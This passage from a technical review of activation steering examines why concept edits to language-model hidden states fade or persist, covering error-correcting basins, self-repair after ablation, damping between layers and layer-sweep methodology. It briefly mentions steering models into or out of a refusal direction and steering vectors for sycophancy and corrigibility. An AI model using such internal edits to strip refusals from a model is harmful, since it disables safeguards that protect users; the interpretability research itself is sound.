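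Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, applied this idea to steering. They traced circles through natural hidden states and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of a circle. Near a natural state, the layers kept neighbouring states close together, in what the researchers call a basin. A barrier, where the layers stretched the circle strongly, usually separated two natural states. Pairs of artificial states with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally lacked this barrier.

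They then moved hidden states across such barriers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they shifted the state at only the first token of the response to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states at later tokens also fell into that basin. In another test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese at layer 16. They chose the steering strength for each token so that the edited state landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text unlike the data used for tuning, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. Choosing each token's strength with hindsight gave 82.4%.

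The gain of three percentage points is small, but it supports the prediction that some edits fail by undershooting or overshooting a basin. It also suggests that correction by later layers can help an edit. These layers may pull a weak edit back towards the original concept, but they may draw the state further towards the new concept once the edit has crossed the boundary.

### Whether concept directions escape correction

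There is a theoretical reason to expect later layers to suppress concept edits less than noise. Many researchers think that language models represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap slightly. Each active concept then produces a little interference along the other concepts' directions. To compute with overlapping directions, a network needs to suppress this interference while preserving the active concepts.

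Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, they rotated the hidden state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and found the angle at which the second-to-last layer's state began to change substantially. They tested pairs of directions, such as the mean-difference directions for wealth and gender, and mixtures of each pair. If the network specifically lets changes along concept directions through, a mixture should need a larger rotation than either pure direction, because it is only partly aligned with each.

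They summarise the result with an exponent p in the equation

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

Here x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, each measured in units of the push that would be enough on its own. When p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, so a mixture works as well as a pure direction. When p is higher, a mixture needs a larger push. An equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for a pure direction, as shown in the last column below.

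| Direction | Exponent p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for a concept | 2.30 (median) | 5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 2.19 (median) | 3% |
| Random | 2.02 (median) | 0.3% |
| Known feature in a toy network | 3–3.4 | 12–15% |

Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another control used differences between randomly paired hidden states, which resemble mean differences in everything except their meaning, and it also gave an exponent of 2.02. As the researchers rotated the mean-difference directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Exponents above 2 also appeared in five other models, and for edits at layers 5, 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

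So the network also corrects changes along concept directions, since plateaus exist along them too. These changes leave the plateau only slightly sooner than changes along mixtures do. The true advantage of concept directions over mixtures may be larger, because a mean difference only approximates the direction the network uses. In the toy network, directions with a cosine of 0.8 to the true feature had an exponent of only 2.3–2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general learned robustness rather than the correction of interference.

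### A probe edit that faded

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) followed a concept edit directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it, after each sentence, to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a concept such as happiness or fear applied. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, to get a finer measure than a whole number. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped there and rescues them. The model's happiness rating fell and then recovered.

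They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the hidden state at the end of the story so far, in runs where the model had not been asked about emotions. They chose to edit layer 9 of 32 because the probes were close to their most accurate there, with a typical error for emotions of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. To make an edit, they scaled the probe's weight vector to length one, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the hidden state.

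The single-layer probe edit did not change the model's ratings. To find out why, Bigelow and colleagues applied the probes from other layers to the edited run. The happiness reading rose at the edited layer but returned to normal within a few layers. When they edited a span of layers, the change lasted to the output. The main text gives this span as seven layers, but an appendix caption lists layers 7–14, which is eight. A mean-difference edit changed the ratings even when applied at a single layer. It affected other concepts less than the probe edit did, but its largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

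Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers correct the edit. But they inferred this from the probes' readings and did not measure how any later component responded. The vector may instead have stayed in the stream without later layers using it.

The rise in the probe's reading at the edited layer is not evidence either way, because adding a vector along a linear probe's weights always raises its reading. Each later layer k has its own probe, with weights w_k. If the residual stream carried the added vector v forward unchanged, the reading at layer k would change by w_k·v, which is close to zero if w_k and v are nearly perpendicular. In that case, the readings would fade even if no layer had removed v.

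An accurate probe can give a poor edit direction. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state is c + 3t and the second is t, where c is the story's happiness and t is its topic. The best linear probe for happiness has direction (1, −3), because subtracting three times the second entry from the first cancels the topic and leaves c. An edit of length one along this direction raises the probe's output by 3.16 but the first entry by only 0.32. If later layers use only the first entry to detect happiness, the edit will have little effect on the model despite the large change in the probe's output. If happy and sad stories cover the same topics, the mean-difference direction is (1, 0), and an edit of length one raises the first entry by 1.

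The success of the one-layer mean-difference edit fits this explanation. If later layers undid every unusual change in happiness, they should have undone this edit too, so its success is evidence against such general self-repair. Later layers might still selectively correct unnatural combinations, such as the one the probe edit produces in the example, where happiness rises but the second entry moves in a way that no ordinary change of mood would cause. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe would be consistent with this. The advantage that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured for mean-difference directions also suggests selective correction, but a difference of about 5% seems too small to explain why one edit worked and the other failed completely.

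Edit strength could also explain the difference. Bigelow and colleagues scaled the probe vector to length one, but their formula leaves the mean-difference vector at its natural length. The same multiplier could therefore produce a much larger mean-difference edit, which might cross a plateau boundary that the probe edit did not reach. The edit across several layers does not resolve this, because its total strength may also have been greater. It also added each layer's own probe direction, which automatically raised those probes' readings.

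Measuring how much of the added vector remains at each later layer could separate these explanations. If the vector remains while the probe readings fade, later layers are probably not using it. If it shrinks, something is cancelling it, and holding later components at their original outputs, as McGrath and colleagues did, could identify which ones cancel it. The same uncertainty applies to the speaker-sex edit in Wav2Vec2, because Bourrel and colleagues also measured its fading with probes.

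### Edits that persist

Other edits remain detectable for many layers. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors, each at a single layer, to improve maths answers. At every later layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the displacement that the edit caused at each token and the average displacement. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the edit. It then declined but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was lowest in the middle layers and then rose. The edits therefore kept pushing different tokens in a partly shared direction.

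That direction changed, however, and after a few layers the displacement was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues had trained at those layers. Anyone who used the later vectors to check for an earlier edit might have concluded that it had disappeared, even though it was still improving the model's answers. The fading probe readings in *Stories in Space* could be misleading in the same way, but in that study the model's ratings didn't change.

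Two perpendicular vectors can sometimes have the same effect on behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues tested for this by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. They conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Their training favoured persistence, because it rewarded vectors for changing the final answer. The results therefore give little indication of how often a probe or mean-difference vector would last as long.

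Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 with vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features. The steering was meant to make the model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. To follow a single edit, Morise gave the model fixed text, briefly applied the edit at one layer, and compared the pattern of active features with the pattern typical of questions. Measurements at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31 (the final layer) showed a structured response to the edit.

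This comparison sums over all features, so it can detect a lasting change without showing that the intended type of question survived. Morise's tests of generated text provide more direct evidence. With sustained edits at layer 16, the best score for matching the intended type exceeded 0.9 out of 1 for four of the seven types. In Gemma-2-9B, edits at layers 20 and 31 of 42 both worked. These middle and late edits changed the output as intended, but Morise did not test whether early edits would too.

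### Recovery in the generated text

An edit that reaches the output may not control the whole answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while an edit pushed it towards body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the edit was still active.

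The researchers set the strength of each edit so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved its score in 3.8%. The other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count leaves out answers in which a model returned to the topic without announcing it. In a separate sweep of strengths, recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated level, where an edit could distract the model without making it incoherent.

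The model can recover this way without detecting the edit in its hidden states, because reading its own off-topic words is sometimes enough to prompt a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginnings of off-topic answers without steering it. It tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it tried in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The ongoing edit therefore made a successful correction less likely.

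The text after a correction is harder to explain. Relevant text already on the page helps a model stay on topic, so McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of continuation, all with steering active:

| Continuation | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No relevant text beforehand | 8.7 |
| After relevant text of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

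The preceding text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's specific wording or from an internal mechanism. Some evidence supports an internal contribution. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to self-correction reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce recovery.

The choice of layer complicates the comparison between models. McKenzie and colleagues edited Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through the network because this gave better results than the layer on which the autoencoder had been trained. They edited three of the smaller models about 60% of the way through. Llama-3.3-70B had 47 layers left after the edit, compared with 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, which may partly explain why it recovered more often. In Gemma-2-27B, the researchers tried two layers and kept the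 one that produced more resistance, but the rate still stayed below 1%. They did not run a full layer sweep on any model, so the gap cannot be attributed to model size alone.

### How a change can grow while its concept content disappears

Noise added at early layers of LLaMA-2-7B often grew in later layers, but the early probe edit in Llama-3.1-8B faded. Both results can be true because the noise experiment measured the size of the whole change, while the probe experiment measured a concept reading. After an edit, the change can grow in other directions while the part that carries the concept shrinks.

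Suppose an edit starts with a concept part of length 4 and a perpendicular, unrelated part of length 1. Each layer shrinks the concept part by 20% and enlarges the unrelated part by 20%.

| Layers after the edit | Concept part | Unrelated part | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

After twelve layers, the total change has more than doubled, but less than a tenth of the concept part remains. Measuring the size of the change would suggest that the later layers amplified the edit, while a concept probe would suggest that the edit had washed out. The edit could also make the output worse without moving it towards the intended concept, much as random rotations raised the prediction loss in Pythia-410M. This would help explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong early edits favoured words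 less closely tied to the concept.

This explanation is an inference, because the noise experiments had no concept to track and Bigelow and colleagues did not report the size of the displacement at later layers. Measuring both the concept and the size of the displacement in the same run would test it.

Early edits can still work as intended. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the hidden state by 30 degrees towards poverty at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, the model continued a neutral sentence about meeting someone by describing a person with no money for food. This rotation moves the state by about 52% of its length, while Wang and colleagues' joy edit was only 12% of the state's length. The joy edit may therefore have been too weak to work at the earliest layers.

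## Ablation experiments and self-repair

Bigelow and colleagues attributed the fading of their probe edit to self-repair, but they measured only probe readings. Ablation experiments measure how later components respond. An ablation replaces one component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, an average output, or the component's output on an unrelated text, and lets the rest of the network run. If later components did not respond, the model's answer would lose exactly what the component had contributed, but in many experiments it loses less.

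### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across this while working out how GPT-2 Small predicts the name that should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The attention component in each of the model's 12 layers consists of 12 parallel units called attention heads, each of which copies its own selection of information from earlier tokens. The researchers scored the model by the logit of the correct name (Mary) minus the logit of the repeated name (John), which averaged 3.56. Three heads in late layers did most of the copying of the correct name to the output, so they called these heads name movers.

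They then ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup heads, now copied the name. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like weaker name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the repeated name.

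Some heads were already lowering the correct answer's logit before the ablation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, it lowers "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. When the name movers are ablated, the head suppresses "Mary" less, so the name recovers some of its logit. Two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the ablation.

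Backup heads do the opposite, attending less to a name that the name movers have already copied and more once the name movers stop. McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads were responding to the correct name's raised logit. They removed the part of the change that lay along that name's row in the output matrix before it reached the backup heads. Most backup heads behaved almost as before, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

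### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 Small was a small model on a narrow task, and it had been through dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that dropout had taught it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues therefore looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, trained without any dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and followed the same procedure for each:

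1. Run the model normally and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer.
2. Replace one layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts to average out the noise.
3. Let the later layers run, and measure each one's direct effect again.

The total compensation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers almost unchanged, but attention layer 20 contributed considerably more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated. In the normal run they lowered the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

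At middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that contributed 2 to the top answer's logit would then lower that logit by only about 0.6. The compensation was also predictable from the layer's direct effect, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance across prompts at layer 23. The 92% measures how closely the compensation tracked the loss, not how much of the loss was restored, and the slope of the fitted line was below one at every layer past 13.

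### Single heads on ordinary text

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time in several model families, using text like that on which the models had trained. For each head and token they calculated

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token, and that ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

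Many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on average, though it rarely restored the whole direct effect. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens later components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right word better without the head. Because of this variation, the 70% from Chinchilla, which is an average for whole layers on one kind of prompt, can't be assumed to apply to a particular edit on a particular sentence.

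Besides heads that take over, Rushing and Nanda examined two sources of self-repair. One is erasure, which they traced to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the output loses 0.3x instead of x. This effect, which they call anti-erasure, can be surprisingly concentrated in a few neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons, the last-layer neuron that contributed most to self-repair compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. However, different prompts involve different neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

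The other source is the final normalisation, which computes nothing about the missing head at all. Its divisor S is proportional to the length of the final hidden state. If ablating a head in the last layer changes this divisor to S′, every surviving contribution to the logit grows by a factor of S/S′, and

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the original logit is 15, the ablated head's direct effect was 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit changes by −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

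The divisor usually shrinks because a head that strongly supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the sum. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

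Measuring only one token's logit exaggerates how much rescaling helps the model's prediction, because rescaling raises the competing tokens' logits too. Suppose the runner-up in the example has a logit of 12, to which the head contributed nothing. The gap between the two tokens was 3 before the ablation. The ablation alone would reduce it to 2.5, and rescaling brings it to 1.02 × 2.5 = 2.55. Normalisation therefore restores 0.29 of the top token's logit but only 0.05 of the gap.

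Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, but they warn that this figure is not precise. They kept only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the uncapped ratios were extreme. Because the 30% is an average, it could also arise if normalisation made up the whole loss on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others.

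### Why later components compensate

It is puzzling that models compensate for a missing component, because nobody ablates them during normal use. One explanation is that training rewards robustness. The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work when this happens. They call this conjecture, and it has little direct support. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 Small received further training on the name task, self-repair for one of the name movers rose steadily until an abrupt shift. Training can evidently strengthen self-repair, but it may do so by strengthening all the heads that copy names, without rewarding robustness itself.

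Rushing and Nanda discuss an alternative, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error left in the prediction that the incoming hidden state represents. Several heads can perform the same function. The earliest usually performs it, and a later one does so if it hasn't yet been done. Two of their observations fit this hypothesis well. Backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated, and they began copying names when the researchers gave them the hidden state that the name movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. For example, adding three times the output of one GPT-2 Medium head back into its input reduced that head's direct effect.

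But other heads reinforce themselves, and the hypothesis doesn't fit every kind of head. Heads that look up the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to benefit from self-repair. Tasks that need several heads to act in a fixed order are also hard to describe as repeated corrections of a draft.

Self-repair may instead be a side effect. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's reaction need not serve any purpose. Normalisation is the clearest example, since it rescales whatever it receives. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the rest of self-repair is also ordinary behaviour that ablation makes visible. A component that seems to compensate for the ablated one may already have been opposing it before the ablation.

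Their test used pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail, and four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values on a scale λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each value they measured how much various later units contributed to the original verdict. A backup that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat until λ falls far enough and then jump. Most units instead followed a straight line,

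E(λ) = own + γλ,

where *own* is the unit's contribution at the halfway point and γ is how strongly it responds to the core.

Suppose that *own* is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the normal run, which counts against the verdict, +1 at the halfway point, and +4 after a full swap. An experimenter who ablated the core and compared only two of these values would conclude that a new unit had begun to support the verdict, even though the same unit was still responding to the core at the same rate.

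Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the values in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The proportion of opposing units may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that write words about truth and falsity. These results also come from one task, at one answer token. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the core.

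Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response to swapping a neuron's value in the cases checked, far below the roughly 30% for ablated heads. However, the two figures measure different things, and removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, which swapping a neuron's value need not do.

The straight line is good evidence against emergency backups for these units. It is weaker evidence against iterative inference, because a layer that reduces the remaining error could also respond in proportion to what earlier layers have written. It also does not explain why training produces so much opposition.

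### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Layers often oppose each other in ordinary runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Phi did not show it. When the researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction, which looks just like self-repair.

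Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. They did not test this, but *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) did, by replacing a layer's output with a random vector of the same length and rerunning the next layer. If the next layer selects features by their content, it should oppose a random vector only weakly. Its response to random vectors was strong enough to account for 55–70% of the opposition in the six models where opposition was clear, and 40–50% in three models where it was weaker. In the six, random vectors that shared the overall statistics of the previous layer's outputs accounted for nearly all of it. The next layer also damped the parts of a layer's real output that hurt the prediction and the parts that helped it at almost the same rate.

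Much of this damping comes from the activation function. Each neuron in a modern gated MLP multiplies what it reads by a gate value. With the usual functions, SiLU and GELU, a closed gate gives a value slightly below zero, so the neuron passes on a small negative multiple of its input. If its output weights point roughly the same way as its input weights, this partly cancels that input, and the effects of thousands of such neurons add up. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the presence of the previous layer's output reduced what the next MLP wrote along that output's direction by 34% of the output's length. Setting the negative gate values in that MLP to zero removed the damping. It also did not return when Dam and Gopalakrishnan phased out the negative values during further training, although the resulting model predicted text less well.

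The damping does not require the model to recognize the concept, so a concept edit that adds a vector of similar length should also be damped, though probably somewhat less, as random vectors were. The full damping applies to an edit, but the average cosine between layers understates it because that average includes whatever the next layer would write along the same direction without the edit.

Generic damping can't account for all compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks of a vision model with making changes of equal size that are unrelated to what the block computed, and finds that compensation depends on the block's content. Some interactions between layers aren't compensation. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a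 time raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. If the layers had compensated for one another, removing them together should have raised the error by more than the total. For layers spaced four apart, the joint increase was within 5% of the sum, so the interaction seems to be mostly between neighbours, though its cause is unknown.

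### Why compensation depends on depth

Only components that run after a change can respond to it, and at the very end of the network the only one left is the final normalisation. Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no other component follows a last-layer head, and any self-repair of that head must come from rescaling. If an MLP still follows the change, it can respond by erasing less, and after changes further back, later attention heads can also take over. Results from Chinchilla 7B fit this pattern. Changes in later attention made up much of the response to ablations in earlier layers, while at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. Ablating the very last layers drew almost no response.

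How much the remaining layers respond to an edit depends on their sensitivity to the change as well as their number. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model had much less influence on later layers' computations than early layers did. A late edit has fewer layers after it, and those layers may therefore also respond less. This is consistent with the predictable compensation at layer 23 in Chinchilla, because a response can be small compared with a layer's total output and still offset much of the change in one logit.

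These experiments can't establish that early edits face the most compensation. Ablating an early layer in Chinchilla 7B had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because early layers mainly supply information to later ones. If the direct effect is zero and the ablation lowers the logit by 2, the formula gives a self-repair of −2. Rushing and Nanda describe such cases as breakage in later components. Later layers might still have rebuilt part of the missing information, but a measure based on direct effects cannot separate that from the damage. McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether a layer that restores the logit restores the features the ablated layer would have supplied. The evidence for compensation is therefore strongest for middle and late layers, whereas the puzzling loss of concept edits often happens early.

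### From removing components to editing concepts

A concept edit usually adds content, and the mechanisms behind self-repair may not respond to an addition as they do to a removal. The table lists the expected behavior of each mechanism. The right-hand column is mostly inference, since few of these experiments added a concept.

| Mechanism | When a component is missing | When an edit adds a vector |
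|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Take over the unfinished task | Little reason to change, unless the vector makes a task look finished or unfinished |
| Suppressing heads and erasing neurons | Suppress less | Suppress more, if the vector raises what they respond to |
| Damping in the next MLP | Less writing against the missing output | Writing against part of the vector |
| Final normalisation | Existing logits usually grow | Existing logits usually shrink |

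The last row reverses because adding a vector normally lengthens the stream. At the final layer, a perpendicular vector 12% as long as the hidden state lengthens it by 0.7% and lowers an existing logit of 15 by about 0.1. A vector half as long as the state lowers the same logit to 13.4. Rescaling weakens the model's original preferences, which may help the edit instead of counteracting it, but it also weakens the edit's own contribution by the same factor.

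Attention heads that suppress repeated words could make an edit's success depend on the wording of the prompt. If a joy edit raises the logit of "happy" and the prompt already contains that word, a head like 10.7 in GPT-2 Small would push the logit back down. If the prompt didn't contain the word, the head would have no earlier occurrence to attend to. A grader who scores whole passages for joy might not notice the difference, because the model can express joy with other words.

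The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest to a concept edit, since a full swap gives the core neurons the values they would have had on the opposite statement. Later units pushed the model back towards its original verdict, but the swap still removed 53–57% of its overall preference for the correct answer. When the edit went further than a full swap, the later units' response levelled off. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found that the next layer's ability to correct began to decline once they had more than doubled a layer's output. They suggest this is why steering often needs large strengths. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tried to test this suggestion with a steering experiment, but the result was inconclusive.

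Edits that delete a concept, for example by removing a refusal direction from the hidden state, resemble ablations more closely. Backup behaviour is a concern for these edits because a later component might write the concept back. The comparison is still loose, because an ablation removes one component's whole output, including material unrelated to the concept. Deleting one direction removes what many components have written along that direction and leaves the rest of their outputs unchanged.

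Ablation experiments and concept edits also differ in how their outcomes are measured. Most of these experiments score one token, often the model's own top answer, at the position of the ablation. A concept edit may act at every position for hundreds of tokens, and its success depends on what the whole text expresses. Compensation that restores 70% of one logit could leave the text unchanged if the model still outputs the original word, or change it completely if the model outputs a different first word and continues from there.

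Self-repair is therefore a plausible reason for an edit to fade, but we can't assume it is the cause. Compensation on ordinary text was usually partial and erratic, so if an edit vanishes completely, as the single-layer probe edit in *Stories in Space* seemed to, either self-repair was unusually strong or there is a different explanation.

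## Layer sweeps that edit every layer in turn

A layer sweep, which tries an edit at each layer in turn, gives the most direct evidence about where it will work. Neither the algebra of the residual stream nor the ablation experiments can predict this. The sweep's result still depends on choices the experimenter makes beforehand, especially the size of the edit at each layer.

### Running a sweep

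A sound sweep goes as follows:

1. Divide the examples into three sets, one for building directions, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score.
2. Build a direction at each layer from that layer's own hidden states.
3. Fix a rule for the length of the edit, and pick several strengths to try under that rule.
4. Edit one layer at a time, always at the same token positions.
5. Score the target concept and the fluency of the text separately, for the unedited model as well as the edited ones.
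6. Repeat the edits with several random directions of the same length at the same layers.
7. Choose the layer and strength on the second set of examples, and report their score on the third.

Choosing a layer and scoring it on the same examples tends to overstate how well the edit works there. Suppose an edit works equally well at all 32 layers of a model, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-scoring layer will then appear, on average, about 6 points better than it is. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because all layers are tested on the same questions and share much of the error. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) avoided this problem by choosing layer 52 for a refusal edit on two development sets, confirming the choice on a third, and fixing the direction before analysing its main cases. It also swept the full depth of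 the model, but only to describe the layers around the chosen one.

How an experimenter combines concept and fluency scores can also change which layer scores best. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages a concept score and a coherence score, each from 0 to 100, so an edit that does nothing to a coherent model can score 50. The best setting for "evil" in Gemma 2 2B scored 55.3, which could mean either moderately evil text with a moderate loss of coherence or almost unchanged text. A harmonic mean separates these cases, giving 55 when both scores are 55 but only 18 when the concept score is 10 and the coherence score is 100.

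Random directions matter most where the measured effect is small, as it was for joy at layer 27 in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*.

### How the size rule can reverse the ranking

Since the residual stream usually lengthens with depth, edits of equal length are not equally large relative to the hidden state. Suppose that the hidden state has length 50 at layer 8 and 200 at layer 24. Suppose also that each percentage point of relative edit size raises the concept score by 2 points at layer 8 and by 3 points at layer 24. Three common size rules then give these results:

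| Size rule | Relative size at layer 8 | Effect at layer 8 | Relative size at layer 24 | Effect at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit has length 10 | 20% | 40 points | 5% | 15 points |
| Every edit is 10% of the hidden state | 10% | 20 points | 10% | 30 points |
| Mean differences at their natural lengths, here 4 and 30 | 8% | 16 points | 15% | 45 points |

Layer 8 ranks first under the first rule and layer 24 under the other two, although the network is the same in every row. No rule is correct for all purposes. Edits of equal length tend to be relatively stronger in early layers. Edits of equal proportion cause comparable initial disturbances, but an early edit still has more layers in which to fade. The natural length moves the hidden state by the average gap between examples with and without the concept, which is easy to interpret, but that gap can change with depth.

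All three rules add the same vector to every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises this because it does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows. If two hidden states have concept values of 1 and 5, adding 4 moves them to 5 and 9. Setting both to 6 requires adding 5 to the first and 1 to the second. This difference matters in a sweep if the unedited concept value also changes from layer to layer.

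Trying several strengths at each layer makes the rule for setting edit size much less important. The experimenter can then compare layers at their best strengths, with the same minimum fluency required of each. This works only if the tested range includes the best strength for every layer. If a layer scores highest at the weakest or strongest setting, the experimenter should extend the range before comparing that layer with others.

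### Early sweeps on Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the sweep a standard part of activation steering. They built mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself). They added and subtracted each layer's vector in Llama 2 Chat and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked at similar depths for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

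The researchers chose the layer on the same 50 questions they used for scoring. That probably did little harm here, since the peak was consistent across neighbouring layers and different behaviours. A more serious limitation is that the sweep scored only the choice between two answer letters. Larger multipliers made the text of open-ended answers worse, and the sweep cannot show which layer best avoids this.

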